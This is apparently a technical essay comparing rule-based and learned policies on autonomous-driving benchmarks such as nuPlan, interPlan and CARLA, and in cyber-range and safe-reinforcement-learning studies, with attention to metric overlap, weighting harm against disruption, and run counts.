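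6. It selects the proposal with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

No part of PDM-Closed is trained. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) note that its emergency brake works only below 5 m/s. PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic and 93 in non-reactive traffic, about 20 points more than PlanCNN.

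### Does the shared traffic explain the lead?

In reactive traffic, the cars around PDM-Closed follow IDM, and so do its own proposals, which could make the traffic unusually easy for it. In non-reactive traffic, the other cars follow the recording instead. PDM-Closed still led PlanCNN by 20 points there, and plain IDM led PlanCNN by 3 points, compared with 5 in reactive traffic. The shared driver model therefore can't be the main reason rules won in 2023.

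PDM-Closed also makes no direct use of the match, since it forecasts other cars at constant speed. It probably benefits indirectly, because IDM cars stay in the middle of their lanes and brake for whatever is in front, which suits a planner that does the same.

The simulated traffic matters more when the heuristic is compared with stronger trained planners, such as Diffusion Planner, a 2025 network that learned to imitate human drivers. The table combines figures from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) and *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025). *nuPlan-R* uses a traffic model trained on recordings, instead of IDM, to drive the cars nearest the planner.

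| Scenarios | Background traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Recording | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Val14 | IDM | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Test14-random | Trained model | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| Test14-hard | Recording | 65.1 | 76.0 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Test14-hard | Trained model | 67.3 | 75.7 |

On ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed leads in every kind of traffic, but its lead on Val14 falls from 9.3 points among IDM cars to 2.9 among recorded ones. On the hard scenarios, it leads only among IDM cars.

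Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may benefit from simplified traffic and that their own traffic model is fairer. The first claim fits the table, but the second is less certain. Their model learned from the same kind of recordings as the imitation planners, so it may just favor those planners instead. On the hard set, the score for a plain replay of the human driver rose from 68.8 to 85.9 when their traffic replaced IDM. This suggests that the new cars behave much like the recorded ones, which helps planners that stay close to the recording. Look also notes that the hard set consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them. One of the five trained planners that Peng and colleagues tested, RasterModel, lost points in the new traffic.

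No kind of background traffic here is neutral between planners. Recorded cars don't react to the planner, and IDM cars don't react to cars in neighboring lanes, even where two lanes are about to merge. An evaluator can at least report how the planners rank under several kinds of traffic and note where the ranking changes.

### Does the shared scoring explain it?

The other overlap is in step 5. Dauner and colleagues say that their scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's metric. It uses the same weights and the same kinds of multipliers, but omits the speed limit, which the proposals obey anyway, and the penalty for making too little progress, which would require knowing how far the human driver went. PDM-Closed therefore scores its proposals by nearly the same rules as the benchmark, without using privileged information.

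The trained planners of 2023 had no such scheme. They were trained to predict what a human driver would do, and their training did not include nuPlan's comfort limits. The drone study by Kunapuli and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, with learned policies optimized for the score and hand-designed controllers tuned for something else.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and run it again, could show how much the copied formula contributes to PDM-Closed's score. Dauner and colleagues removed three other parts but did not change the scorer. In reactive traffic, the score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the forecast.

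A clean test would pair each of two sets of proposals, one from PDM-Closed and one from a trained planner, with each of two scorers, PDM-Closed's own and one written by engineers who had never seen nuPlan's metric. The emergency brake would stay the same throughout. If PDM-Closed lost most of its lead with the independent scorer, the lead came from the copied formula. Judging all four combinations by something outside the formula, such as ratings from driving instructors, would also help show whether copying the metric improves the driving or only the score.

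Later studies have carried out parts of this design, though none cleanly. FlowDrive, another imitation planner, scores 85.4 on Val14 in reactive traffic. It scores 93.0 when its paths are given some extra variation and PDM-Closed's scorer chooses among them. Diffusion Planner gains about ten points from a similar addition. The scoring and checking step therefore helps trained planners a lot too, and once both sides have it, PDM-Closed no longer leads on ordinary scenarios.

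Look wrote sixteen textbook planners with the opposite combination: they use rule-based proposals but choose paths by their own costs instead of a copied scorer. The best on nuPlan samples many smooth curves around the route and takes the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. It scored 90.4 in reactive and 90.0 in non-reactive traffic, two to three points below PDM-Closed, but beat PDM-Closed by 79.3 to 75.2 on the hard scenarios with IDM traffic. Its costs aren't entirely independent of the benchmark, since Look tuned their weights on the official score over 84 training scenarios. Still, a rule-based planner clearly doesn't need a literal copy of the metric to do well. In reactive traffic this planner beats both imitation planners, while in non-reactive traffic it ties with Diffusion Planner and trails FlowDrive by about a point.

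Look's second experiment avoids tuning on the test metric. UniAD is a network that turns camera images into detected objects, forecasts and a path. Look replaced only the last step with his textbook planners and tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. He copied the planners' settings unchanged from a different dataset. The best planner scored 41.8, against 32.0 for UniAD's own, but it was identified as the best of sixteen by its score on this same test. The sixteen averaged about 33.5, and seven of them did worse than UniAD's planner.

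The experiment also shows that a rule-based planner can help diagnose a learned planner's failures. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same detections, so the detections were good enough to avoid those crashes.

Learned planners can also be trained on a reward that resembles the metric. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the route. Violations reduce this reward or cut it off, much like in nuPlan's score. Their planner scored 90.6 in reactive and 91.3 in non-reactive traffic, 1.5 points below PDM-Closed in each.

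A planner can score higher and still drive worse in some respects. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. Its reactive score rose from 81.0 to 87.7, but its peaks in jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) also grew. nuPlan's comfort term does little to discourage rougher driving, because it checks only whether jerk stays within a limit and counts for 2 of 16 points.

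According to *MomADv2* (2026), the newer benchmark NAVSIM adopted the scoring function of PDM, a heuristic planner, as its official metric, which measures progress against a safe upper bound that PDM-Closed computes with privileged information. A researcher who used PDM-Closed as a baseline in NAVSIM would therefore be evaluating it with its own scoring function.

### Who gets the credit in a mixed system

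PDM-Hybrid, which combines a rule-based planner with a trained network, won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, but the network had no effect on the driving.

PDM-Hybrid starts from PDM-Closed's path and adds a correction from a small network, but only to points more than two seconds ahead:

path(*t*) = PDM-Closed's path(*t*) + correction(*t*), with the correction set to zero for *t* ≤ 2 s

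nuPlan's controller reads only the first two seconds of a path before it asks for a new one. The correction therefore never reaches the wheels, and the closed-loop scores stay at 92 and 93. The open-loop comparison covers all eight seconds, and there the correction doubles the score, from 42 to 84.

The competition ranked teams by the average of the three scores. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with 90, ahead of teams with 87 and 85. PDM-Closed, the rule-based part of the hybrid, did all the driving. Judging by its Val14 results, it would have averaged about 76 alone, so the hybrid needed its network to win.

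Dauner and colleagues also varied where the correction begins. When it applied from the start of the path, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58, while the open-loop score rose to 87. When it began at three seconds, the driving stayed the same and the open-loop score dropped to 72. This ablation is a good model for mixed systems in general because it shows which scores change as the learned part gets more or less control.

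Some researchers handle the problem by labeling or excluding the planners affected. *MDG* (2025) marks planners that use prior knowledge of the scoring, including PDM-Closed. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out planners that rely heavily on rule-based correction, because their scores may reflect the quality of the rules as well as the network. Either choice is better than listing such a planner as "learned" without comment, but neither shows how much the network and the rules each contribute.

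Le Large and colleagues measured that. Their system, Mosaic, runs PDM-Closed and the rule-assisted FlowDrive side by side. A shared safety check rejects any path that leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds, a scorer picks the better of the remaining paths, and the car makes an emergency stop if none remains. They tested the parts separately on Val14 in reactive traffic:

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
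|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| Rule-assisted FlowDrive, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no safety check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| Rule-assisted FlowDrive with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

In Mosaic, the safety check prevents collisions, and choosing between two planners raises the score. Adding the second planner doesn't measurably reduce collisions, since counts of 15, 16 and 17 in 1,118 scenarios are too close to tell apart. For safety, the useful part of Mosaic is therefore the hand-written check, which either planner could use on its own.

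Unlike the original checks, this one works at all speeds, and its emergency stop brakes about twice as hard, at 8 m/s² instead of 4.05. The ablation doesn't separate these changes, so the drop from 25 collisions to 17 or 15 could come mostly from harder braking.

How often Mosaic follows each planner is a poor measure of how much that planner contributes. Mosaic follows the path from FlowDrive, the learned planner, in about 71% of steps, but this includes ties, which make up 53% of all steps and go to FlowDrive because Le Large and colleagues chose it as the tie-breaker. When the scores differ, PDM-Closed scores higher more often, in 29% of all steps compared with 19% for FlowDrive. The version of FlowDrive in this comparison also contains rules of its own.

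### Roads the rule was not written for

PDM-Closed nearly solved Val14 even though it can't change lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for example because it placed the car off the road at the start. In another eight, IDM cars did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Most of the rest were basic failures, like getting stuck at a stop line. None required the planner to change lanes in traffic.

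interPlan is a set of 80 scenarios made by adding obstacles, people or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It includes construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers, parked vehicles that block the lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan, and IDM fell from 77 to 31. The trained planners scored lower, between 4 and 25, including GameFormer, which fell from 75 to 11. The rule-based planners generalized as poorly as their critics say, but the imitation planners of the time generalized no better.

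Even the score of 42 should be interpreted with care, because PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the goal lane. It got those points for driving smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. With jaywalkers it scored 48, below plain IDM's 66, partly because its scorer evaluates only two seconds ahead.

The gap could be repaired by hand. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) presents SPDM, which keeps PDM's method but, according to *Driving is a Game* (2025), adds proposals that move into neighboring lanes. With 60 proposals, SPDM scores 63.7 on interPlan, about 50% higher than PDM-Closed, and 91.6 on Val14. With 15, it scores slightly higher on Val14, at 92.3, but drops back to 42 on interPlan. Much of PDM-Closed's narrowness therefore came from its list of candidate paths. Someone still had to notice which proposals were missing and add them, which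 is the kind of upkeep that critics of rule-based systems object to.

Trained planners have since overtaken rule-based planners on both tests. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, without human demonstrations. It scores 94.2 on Val14 in reactive traffic and 70.9 on interPlan. In the table, "imitation" means training on human driving, "RL" means reinforcement learning, and a dash marks a score missing from these studies.

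| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | Val14, non-reactive | interPlan, 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule | 77.3 | 75.6 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule | 92.1 | 92.8 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 proposals | Rule | 92.3 | – | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | Rule | 91.6 | – | 63.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 89.9 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 91.2 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | RL | 90.6 | 91.3 | – |
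| GIGAFLOW | RL | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | RL | 94.2 | – | 70.9 |
| Rule-assisted FlowDrive | Mixed | 93.0 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Mixed | 94.2 | 95.6 | 54.1 |

How a planner is trained matters more here than whether it is trained. The imitation planners remain behind PDM-Closed, and a newer one, *ExecDiffuser* (2026), scores only about 87 on Val14 in reactive traffic and 38.4 on interPlan. The planners that beat the rule-based planner without rule-based help used reinforcement learning, which trained them to recover from their own mistakes.

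The question of shared rules now applies to the winner, TerraZero. Its network trained among IDM cars and PDM-style planners, and IDM cars make up the reactive traffic in the test. TerraZero reports no non-reactive score, which is the result that resolved this concern for rule-based planners in 2023. GIGAFLOW trained by driving among copies of itself, without nuPlan data, and scores nearly as high, so familiarity with IDM traffic is probably not essential. But these comparisons include no non-reactive result for GIGAFLOW either.

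TerraZero's training scenes also contained construction cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, which interPlan tests. Such training is a sensible way to prepare a car for rare events, but it makes the 70.9 result weaker evidence about unanticipated ones. The original comparison deliberately excluded such scenes from the planners' training.

*TerraZero* also criticizes SPDM for needing different settings on the two benchmarks, while one trained network tops both. This is a little unfair, because TerraZero's network takes its reward weights and vehicle limits as inputs, and its researchers set these for each benchmark. They didn't have to retrain the network, but changing SPDM's number of proposals doesn't require rewriting the planner either.

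Scores labeled "interPlan" aren't always comparable. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a larger set of 335 scenarios, on which TerraZero scores 71.3. In *GRID-Planner* (2026), Diffusion Planner scores 52.9, more than twice its 24.7 in the table above, most likely because of the larger set. *GRID-Planner*'s own result of 57.3 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with SPDM's 63.7 or PDM-Closed's 42.

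In another simulator, CARLA, a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite still leads. Jaeger and colleagues ran CaRL on 36 long routes with planned hazards, where it scored 64 and PDM-Lite scored 73. PlanT, a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite, scored 62. PDM-Lite is tied more closely to its benchmark than PDM-Closed was to nuPlan. It reads the type and settings of each upcoming hazard from the test software, then applies a rule written for that hazard. No car could do this on a real road, so PDM-Lite is a reference policy, and its nine-point lead over CaRL doesn't show that rule-based planners drive better.

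## Scoring harm prevented against the cost of intervening

An evaluator needs two numbers for each policy: the harm *H* that still happened, and the disruption *D* that the policy's own interventions caused. An emergency brake that fires at every shadow prevents crashes but barely lets the car move, while one that never fires causes no delay but prevents no crashes. A single total can make either brake look good, depending on how it weighs crashes against delay.

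The harm a policy prevented is *H*₀ − *H*, where *H*₀ is the harm under the do-nothing baseline. Skipping that baseline can give a policy credit for harm it didn't prevent. In several rounds of the cyber-range experiments, a fault made the automated attacker ineffective. Nyberg and colleagues credited the defenders with blocking the attacker, and noticed the fault only when they compared the results with a defender that did nothing. After that, they ran the attacker without a defender at the start of each day.

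### From two numbers to one ranking

A policy that causes less harm and less disruption than another is better, whichever of the two matters more. When one policy causes less harm and the other causes less disruption, the ranking depends on the scoring method.

The simplest method is a weighted sum, *J* = *wH* + *D*, where a lower *J* is better. The weight *w* is the amount of disruption worth accepting to avoid one unit of harm. Two policies tie at

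*w** = (*D*₁ − *D*₂)/(*H*₂ − *H*₁)

Suppose that over 1,000 trips, brake 1 allows one crash and wastes 500 minutes, while brake 2 allows three crashes and wastes 100 minutes. Brake 1 allows two fewer crashes but wastes 400 more minutes, so the brakes tie if a crash counts as 200 wasted minutes. If a crash counts as 100 minutes, brake 2 is better, with a total loss of 400 minutes against 600 for brake 1. If a crash counts as 1,000 minutes, brake 1 is better, with a total loss of 1,500 minutes against 3,100 for brake 2.

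Another method sets a limit on harm and picks the best performer within it:

maximize *R*(*π*) subject to *C*(*π*) ≤ *d*

*R* is the average reward of policy *π*, *C* is its average cost and *d* is the cost limit. Disruption has no separate term, but it lowers the reward.

The last method lets us make the choice later. Most rules have a threshold *δ*, such as the safety margin in the braking rule. Running a rule at many thresholds gives a curve of points (*D*(*δ*), *H*(*δ*)), its disruption and harm at each threshold. One rule is clearly better than another if its curve has less harm at every level of disruption. If the curves cross, the better rule depends on how much disruption is acceptable.

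### A rule that acts on every alert

The cyber-range study uses a weighted sum. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes on their network of 37 virtual machines. Every 30 seconds, the defender checked for new alerts and could shut a machine down, cut it off from the other parts of the network, or wait. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score for one time step is

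Σ (confidentiality + integrity) over compromised machines + Σ availability over machines shut down + ½ Σ availability over machines cut off

The payroll server, for example, has ratings of 2, 5 and 5. Defenders lose 7 points per step while an intruder controls it, 5 while it is shut down and 2.5 while it is cut off. They could not undo an action, so after responding to a false alarm they kept losing points until the episode ended. With a step every 30 seconds, they would lose about 1,200 points by shutting down the payroll server at the start.

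The hand-written rule and the two trained agents read the same kind of database, which lists the machines, their connections, availability ratings and alerts. The trained agents are relational, so like KEEP, they can handle a changing number of machines. The five human operators used a log dashboard and a web form with the same two commands. The table shows average costs with simulated employees at work, so lower is better.

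| Defender | Exploratory attacker: harm | Disruption | Total | Direct attacker: harm | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained on clean alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
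| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The rule prevented 81% of the exploratory attacker's harm, but its total score was worse than doing nothing. The agent trained on noisy alerts prevented less harm, 72%, but caused about half as much disruption as the rule. Against the same attacker, the human operators allowed slightly less harm than the rule and caused about a tenth as much disruption.

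The rule intervenes often because it acts on any alert, including false ones. The system watches for attack steps such as attempted logins. With employees at work, it falsely reported each kind of step in 3.3% of time steps, or about eight times over 240 time steps.

The rule also ignores the ratings. If shutting down a machine prevents a compromise that would otherwise last as long as the shutdown, it is worthwhile only when the probability of that compromise exceeds availability/(confidentiality + integrity). For the payroll server, this is 5/7, or 71%. For the file server, with ratings of 2, 2 and 4, it is 100%, so shutting it down can be worthwhile only if it stops the attacker from spreading. A rule that compared the strength of the evidence with this ratio would be just as readable and probably a stronger baseline. A rule that waited for a second alert might be too. The noise-trained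 agent's lead of 3,560 points is therefore over the version of the rule that intervenes most readily.

Part of the human lead may come from better information. The operators could read the log entries, while the automated defenders saw only the output of a hand-made alert mapping. Nyberg and colleagues built that mapping to miss as little as possible, even though this meant more false alerts. The human sample is also tiny. Against the direct attacker, the three operators' totals were 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497, and only one of them beat doing nothing.

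### How the weight picks the winner

The totals above count a point of harm and a point of disruption equally, so *w* = 1. At other weights, the ranking changes. For the rule and the noise-trained agent against the exploratory attacker, the tie is at (10,107 − 5,565)/(3,032 − 2,050), or about 4.6. The same calculation for every pair gives the range of weights in which each automated defender has the lowest total:

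| Best automated defender | Exploratory attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Below 0.7 | Below 3.4 |
| Trained on noisy alerts | 0.7 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 22 |
| Hand-written rule | 4.6 to 10 | 22 to 85 |
| Trained on clean alerts | Above 10 | Above 85 |

Every defender scores best at some weighting, including the clean-trained agent, which came last at equal weights. The weights at which the ranking changes are approximate, because the noise-trained agent's harm against the exploratory attacker had a standard deviation of 2,150 points, more than twice the 982 points that separate it from the rule. The table also compares already trained policies, not the methods used to produce them. At a weight of 5, developers would retrain the agent with that weight, and it might then beat the rule again.

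In a similar calculation, Nyberg and colleagues concluded that harm from the direct attacker would have to count roughly 30% more before any automated agent was worth using. Their averages support this only without simulated employees, where an agent breaks even when harm counts 1.25 times as much. With employees, harm would have to count 3.4 times as much. Their printed formula also applies the weight in the opposite direction from their explanation, so anyone reusing it should check which end of the scale stands for harm.

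Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of planning and scheduling tasks, make such a sweep part of their standard evaluation. They first discard every algorithm that another one beats on both reward and violations. They then score the rest with

*S*_α = *α* × reward − (1 − *α*) × violations

for 101 values of *α* from 0 to 1, after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The algorithm that wins over the largest part of the range counts as the best.

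The sweep shows where rankings change, but using it to name an overall winner again requires an implicit choice of weight. On the raw costs for the exploratory attacker, doing nothing would win over 41.5% of the range of weights and the noise-trained agent over 40.7%. After rescaling across the four automated defenders, the agent would win over 43% and doing nothing over 34%, even though only the units changed and the defenders behaved identically. Adding a reckless random baseline could change the scale again. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large violations and so favor high-reward methods.

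A weight can also hide in the environment's own score, as the charge for each Restore does in CAGE Challenge 4.

### Comparing whole curves

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020), an early comparison of rules and learned policies over many settings, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. Random winds pushed it out on about a quarter of flights. A switch could stop the rotors and open a parachute, which kept the drone from drifting far but ended the mission.

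The rule-based switch opens the parachute when the drone is within *δ* of the edge of the box. The learned switch estimates the value of opening the parachute and of continuing, each as a weighted sum of a few measurements. Its training reward was −1 for leaving the box and −*α* for opening the parachute, so a larger *α* made it open the parachute less readily. Lazarus and colleagues ran the rule with several values of *δ* and the learned switch with several values of *α*, all with the same random seed, and plotted how often each version opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside. Across the whole plot, the learned switch kept the drone inside more often for the same rate of parachute use.

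If the rule had been tested at only one threshold, the conclusion could have depended on which one. Suppose the learned switch opens the parachute on 30% of flights and keeps the drone inside on 95%. A rule with a large *δ* might open the parachute on 60% and keep the drone inside on 98%, which makes the learned switch look efficient. With a small *δ*, those figures might be 15% and 85%, which makes the learned switch look safe. Neither comparison shows how often the rule keeps the drone inside when it also opens the parachute on 30% of flights. An evaluator who can't plot a whole curve should at least adjust *δ* until the two switches intervene equally often, then compare the harm.

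Even when the comparison uses a whole curve, the two policies have different inputs. The learned switch received the drone's speed and distance from the edge, as well as the wind, while the rule received only the distance. The rule therefore treats a drone flying along the edge, one meter from it, the same as one heading straight out from that distance, though the first is in much less danger. A rule that divided the distance by the outward speed would be a fairer baseline and would still have a single threshold. The rule also helped train the learned switch. When training started from random weights, the switch opened the parachute in every episode, so Lazarus and colleagues started its training from episodes flown with the rule.

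*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares a fixed threshold for switching to a safe policy with one that adapts to prediction errors. In familiar conditions, the adaptive switch had fewer violations, but it handed control to the safe policy on over twice as many steps. It may have had fewer violations because it detects danger better, or only because it intervenes more often. Raising the fixed threshold until both switches intervene equally often would help show which.

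*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) varies the threshold for both the learned method and the conventional switch. The learned method does better on most tasks and about equally well on glucose regulation. At the most cautious setting, the two methods converge because the safe policy is always in control. Guards on language-model agents have a similar curve, where the disruption is the actions they wrongly block.

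### Reporting the best result within a limit

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, use a cost limit to compare trained agents on six tasks built on the video game Doom. In one, Armament Burden, the agent earns reward for collecting weapons and delivering them to a base, and incurs cost for carrying more than its capacity. The results table highlights the highest reward among methods within the limit, or the lowest cost if no method meets it. These are the results at the easiest level, where the limit appears to be about 50:

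| Method | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 9.68 | 109.30 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a penalty during training to keep cost near the limit | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost exceeds the limit | 8.60 | 40.72 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty more simply than PPOPID | 7.51 | 52.41 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 5.47 | 3.67 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of its allowance remains | 2.33 | 32.87 |

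PPOPID ranks first under this limit. P3O would rank first with a limit of 45, and PPOCost with a limit of 40. If cost is instead subtracted from reward with a weight of 1, PPOCost ranks first with a score of 1.80, while PPOPID scores −40.80. PPOPID overtakes PPOCost only if the weight is below about 0.08.

Changing the cost limit after training is unfair to methods that were trained to stay near it. PPOPID used nearly all of its limit of 50 because it was trained to stay close to that number, and with a limit of 40 it would have been trained toward 40. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains such methods separately for each limit, and reports cost as a fraction of the limit so that the limit is always 1. A heuristic with adjustable thresholds should also be retuned for each limit.

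Tomilin and colleagues did not include a hand-written rule, but they recorded a human player, who earned a reward of 18.60 at a cost of 42.83. The reward was about twice that of any trained method in the table, and the cost was lower than PPOPID's. The player could use more of the game's controls, which may explain part of the gap. The player also discarded very heavy weapons far from the base, a strategy that no trained method learned and that a heuristic could implement in one line.

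When results are summarized over many tasks, the preferred method can depend on the measure used. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested trained methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 settings in all. P3O had the highest safe reward in eight settings and PPOLag in only two, but PPOLag stayed within the limit in 96% of settings, compared with 71% for P3O. P3O is therefore the better choice by number of wins, while PPOLag suits someone who needs dependable compliance.

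A limit can also be too loose or too strict to separate the methods. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, even PPO, which ignores cost, ended within the limit at the easiest level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one limit of 20 to several tasks, and on two of them every method's reward fell to near zero. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit to zero, PPOLag mostly learned to stand still, which the do-nothing baseline does without training.

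These limits apply to averages, which can hide rare disasters. The *CRAX* evaluation averages cost over 128 episodes and compares the result with a limit of 25. An average of 20 could mean a cost of 20 in every episode, or 127 episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 2,560. Reporting the share of episodes above the limit and the cost of the worst episode would distinguish these cases.

Final averages also omit harm during training. In one *CRAX* task, a humanoid robot must walk below a speed limit. P3O met the task's cost limit at the end of training, but its average excess during training was larger than the limit itself. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but if an agent learns on a real machine, the comparison should include any harm from training the agent or tuning the rule there.

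### Who should set the limit or the weight

Tomilin and colleagues chose their default limits by experiment, to make the tasks challenging while leaving some margin for error. This is a sensible way to design a benchmark, but it means that a "safe" label in the results table is weak evidence that the harm was acceptable. Ramanujam and colleagues use a limit of 25 for violations in inventories and power grids, and *CRAX* uses 25 for robots that touch hazards or break speed limits. The units are unrelated, so the number can't reflect how much harm is tolerable in each case.

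*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) found that safety rates varied greatly with the cost limit, and recommends choosing the limit together with the algorithm. That makes sense for the limit used in training, which can be tuned like any other setting. But a patient's tolerance for a dangerous lactate level doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the limit used to judge the result has to be set separately. Otherwise, researchers could choose the one that suits their method.

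The choice between a limit and a weight depends on the harm. *Position* (2025) argues for limits when a requirement is non-negotiable, because under a fixed weight a large enough reward can offset any violation. It concedes that some preferences have no clear threshold, and a weight suits those better.

It is also hard to choose a weight in advance that will produce a particular level of harm. In one *HASARD* task, an agent climbs down into a cave and incurs cost for injuries from falling. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost on this task, the average cost was 399 with a weight of 0.5 on cost and 2.3 with a weight of 1. A designer who wanted a cost of 50 would have to search between those weights, and might not find one that gives it.

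The people who run the system and bear the harm should set the limit or weight before they see which policy it favors. In the cyber-range study, an outside party that had also designed the network's functions rated the machines. Nyberg and colleagues then chose to add the ratings together and to count a machine that was cut off at half its rating. Adding the ratings treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2, which isn't obvious when ratings from 1 to 5 express priorities.

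An operator can check such a weight by expressing it as a trade between intrusion and downtime. Under the study's score, an hour with an intruder on the payroll server is as bad as 1.4 hours with the server off. Someone who would accept seven hours of downtime to avoid that hour of intrusion is using a weight of 5. With that weight applied to the whole network, the hand-written rule is the best automated defender against the exploratory attacker, about 370 points ahead of the agent trained on noisy alerts. Readers can calculate this because the study reports harm and disruption separately.

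## How many runs, and under which conditions

In the cyber-range study, each defender played about 30 episodes, spread over four combinations of attacker and user activity, so each average in the tables comes from only about eight episodes. Against the exploratory attacker, with simulated employees at work, Nyberg and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4,745 points for the agent trained on noisy alerts and 1,467 for the hand-written rule. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, and it estimates how much an average would typically vary across repeats of the experiment.

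With eight episodes per defender, the standard error of the difference between the two defenders is about 1,760 points. The agent's lead of 3,560 points at equal weights is about two standard errors, which is borderline for so few episodes. The rule's 370-point lead at a weight of 5 is far too small to distinguish from noise. Against the direct attacker, scores varied much less, so the agent's lead of 3,713 points is about nine standard errors.

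### Where the variation comes from

| Source | In the braking task | Which scores it affects | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Traffic, road friction and sensor noise differ | All | Run many environment seeds |
| Sampling | The policy draws its brake pressure from a probability distribution | Learned policies that sample, random baselines | Repeat the same environment seeds with new policy seeds |
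| Training run | A network trained the same way from another seed brakes later | Learned methods | Retrain several times |
| Designer's choices | Another engineer picks a larger safety margin | Heuristics | Have several people write the rule |

Fixed rules have no training runs to repeat, and most don't sample their actions, but they still need many episodes because the situations vary. The braking rule always brakes at the same distance for a given speed, but the car may stop in time on a dry road and hit the truck on ice. Results also vary in CAGE Challenge 4, where Rice and colleagues report a 40.7-point gap between their hand-written defenders with and without decoys. Their interval for that gap implies that the difference varied by about 140 points from episode to episode.

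The designer's choices can affect the score even more. In the same simulator, the winning heuristic scored −113.81 and Silva's simple rule scored −8,124. One rule therefore can't represent all heuristics, just as one checkpoint (a saved set of network weights) can't represent a training method.

The claim being tested determines what an evaluator has to repeat. An organization choosing between one checkpoint and one playbook needs to run both on many scenarios and, if the checkpoint samples its actions, repeat the checkpoint's runs with several policy seeds. A researcher who claims that reinforcement learning produces better defenders than rule-writing also needs several training runs and several rule-writers.

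### How much of a score is the policy's own sampling

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, the graph-based defender, on the same 100 environment seeds four times, changing only the seed for its action sampling. They could then split the variance of an episode's score into a part that stays with the scenario and a part that changes with the sampling:

total variance = 21.03² + 59.39² = 442 + 3,527 = 3,969

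Sampling accounts for 3,527 of the 3,969, or 88.9% (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%). A few episodes contribute much of this, and without the five most variable ones, the share falls to 72.0%.

This doesn't mean that KEEP's decisions matter eight times as much as luck on the network. If KEEP samples a different action early in an episode, the attacker meets a different network and makes different moves, and all the consequences count as sampling variance. A rule that never samples would face the same kind of luck, but the environment seed alone would determine it, so the rule's scores could vary just as much from one seed to the next.

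The challenge's evaluation script seeds the environment but not the policy, so its results aren't repeatable for a policy that samples. When Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode command twice, KEEP scored −196.5 and −181.

An evaluator might try to remove this noise by always taking the network's most probable action. For KEEP, this changed the score from −187.32 to −552.22 on the same 100 environment seeds. This may be because a policy without sampling can keep repeating an action that isn't working, while sampling eventually breaks the loop. Nyberg and colleagues used the most probable action for their trained agents. Either mode can be right, but the evaluator should test the one that the organization will deploy and report which it was.

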